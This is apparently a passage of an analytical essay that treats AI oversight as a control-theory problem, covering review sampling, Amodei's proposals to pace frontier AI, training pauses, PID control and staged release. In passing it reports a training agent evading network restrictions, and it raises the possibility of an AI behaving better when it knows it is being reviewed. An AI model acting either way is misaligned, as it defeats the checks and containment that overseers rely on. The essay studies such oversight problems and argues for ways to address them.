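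Reviewers who check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no serious error can be 95% confident that fewer than about one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong. An AI that makes a million decisions a day could still make up to 1,000 serious errors in that time. If a new model takes over every seven weeks, the reviewers have to check about 60 decisions a day to regain the same confidence before the next replacement. Reviewers can also miss errors in reasoning that they cannot follow. If the AI behaves better when it recognises that it is being reviewed, checking more decisions does not help.

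Forecasts are easier to check because people can compare them with what happens. But a good forecasting record under present policies is weak evidence about the effects of an untried policy, just as a bather who never moves the tap learns little about what moving it would do.

Amodei opposes fully delegating AI research to models. He considers it dangerous for any company to let models build their successors, which then build their own, without human intervention or understanding.

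### Slowing the plant

Slowing a system's change and observing it more often both reduce how much it drifts between observations. Slower change also reduces the error caused by delays that better instruments cannot shorten, such as the time it takes to pass a law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

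In September 2026 Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", a phrase he links to a July letter of the same name. Training would continue, but developers would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

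He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them would have taught researchers little about those risks. In system identification terms, the data lacked excitation. Today's models show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

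OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training for short periods. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* and Axios's August coverage describe a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. After a training agent evaded network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The companies paused in response to particular failures. A pause that ends when a safeguard is ready may be too short for outsiders to learn how the system behaves.

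According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei suggests that legislation should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

If a company produced a frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep helping with the research. Fourteen days is much shorter than Transluce's six weeks or Apollo's four months at OpenAI, so a new model could be improving its successor well before an assessment of that length was finished.

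Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the wait would add up to 84 days over six generations of models. He thinks Anthropic should abandon the project if it might kill everyone, whatever its competitors do. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei wants to combine any slowdown with restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

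Others oppose slowing down. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, although on the same day he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited his company's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

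If research continues while releases wait, the public gets the same total change later, in one larger jump, so the delay helps only if people use it to learn. A pause at the frontier also does not stop firms from adopting models already on sale, so the wider economy may keep changing at nearly the same speed.

### Feedback that needs only bounds

Some plants can be regulated without an estimate of their parameters. The standard method is PID control, which computes the input from the error e, the gap between the target and the measured output:

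u = k_p e + k_i ∫e dt + k_d de/dt

A PID controller adds three terms. The first responds to the present error, the second responds to the accumulated error and removes lasting offsets, and the third responds to the error's rate of change. Guo notes that more than 95% of industrial control loops use PID, although engineers believe that many are poorly tuned.

Cheng Zhao and Guo proved in 2017 that such a controller can handle a wide class of unknown plants. The plant has a position x and a velocity v, and its acceleration is f(x, v) + u. The controller does not know f. It knows only that f never rises by more than L₁ per unit of position and never changes by more than L₂, up or down, per unit of velocity. Suppose that k_p is above L₁, k_d is above L₂, k_i is positive, and

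(k_p − L₁)(k_d − L₂) > k_i + L₂√(k_i(k_d + L₂))

Then the position converges to any fixed target from any starting point, for every f in the class.

In an example from Guo's lecture, f is *a* sin x + *b*v, where *a* and *b* are unknown numbers between −1 and 1, so L₁ and L₂ are both 1. His settings correspond to k_p = 15, k_i = 7 and k_d = 9, which make the left side of the condition 112 and the right side about 15. The controller reaches the target without identifying *a* or *b*.

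The theorem allows L₁ and L₂ to be any size, whereas in Xie and Guo's discrete-time problem no control law works once the slope limit reaches 3/2 + √2. The PID controller avoids this limit because it observes and acts continuously, so its ability to handle an unknown plant depends on how fast it can do both. With the gains above, the loop becomes unstable if the measurements arrive more than about 0.15 second late, even when *a* and *b* are both zero. Knowing less about the plant calls for larger gains, which generally require shorter delays.

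The theorem also assumes that f does not change over time. If an outside force on the plant grows steadily by r per second, the position settles r/k_i away from the target. With k_i = 7, a force growing by 0.7 per second leaves an error of 0.1. This is a lag error, like that of an estimator following a steady trend.

A regulator could use the same principle by raising a fee on AI companies when measured harm is above a target and lowering the fee when harm is below it. The regulator would not need a model of the companies, but it would have to know that a higher fee reduces harm, and roughly how strongly. It would also need prompt measurements that the companies could not manipulate. Because companies pursue their own objectives, a difficulty Guo raised about social and economic systems, a higher fee might not reduce harm, or the companies might manipulate the measurements. This kind of feedback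 also cannot be used to choose the target or predict the effect of an untried policy.

### Change in measurable steps

Companies can also release a change in stages, so that each step is small, starts at a known time and leaves some users unaffected for comparison. This creates the variation needed for identification.

The size of the first stage matters most when reports arrive late. Suppose 100,000 people use a system each day, one user in 1,000 suffers some harm, and a new version doubles that rate. Detecting the increase reliably takes about 10,000 users of the new version. The illustrative results below assume that reports arrive ten days late, that the company withdraws the version as soon as it detects the problem, and that the users are different each day.

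| Share of users who get the new version | Days until withdrawal | Extra people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 11 | 110 |
| 100% | about 10 | about 1,010 |

Releasing the new version to everyone halves the time to detection but harms about 50 times as many people.

All this depends on being able to withdraw the new version. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants a government agency that can block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, similar to the authorities that inspect aircraft. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that others have downloaded. Withdrawal also becomes harder as people come to depend on a model. In METR's second trial, some developers refused to work without AI. Staged release can also miss harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a system, such as a fall in wages across an occupation.

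Anthropic's waiting period works as a stage within research because it gives people a chance to study one model before that model changes the next. This works only if they can delay the next step. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits but doubts that the proposed tests and audits have enough force behind them.

### Combining the responses

The five responses affect the learning problem differently.

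| Response | Drift per observation | Accuracy people need | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators and faster reporting | Lower | Unchanged | Enough access, and people who act on the findings |
| Learning and decisions by AI | Lower for the AI, but not for the people checking it | Lower if the AI shares their aims | A way to verify those aims |
| Slower development | Lower if the economy slows too | Unchanged | Agreement among competitors |
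| Feedback without a model | Unchanged | Lower | Known bounds and short delays |
| Staged, reversible release | Lower for each release | Lower, because mistakes stay small | The ability to withdraw a version |

Several moderate changes can together offset a large increase in speed. If the economy's drift rose tenfold, halving that rate, collecting 2.5 times as many observations and tolerating 26% more error would be enough to compensate. The extra error would double the allowed drift, which grows with the cube of the tolerated error. Delays would still have to fall to about a quarter of their current length.

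Some responses depend on others. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any agreement to slow down, since competitors need to know that everyone is keeping to it. Feedback without a model depends on faster observation, because its strong corrections become dangerous when the data are old.

Learning and control can conflict. A feedback rule that holds an outcome steady also removes the variation people could use to learn how the system responds. If the fee changes only in response to harm, the records may not show how much harm a different fee would prevent. Charging some companies a new rate earlier than others would supply that information but would make control less even.
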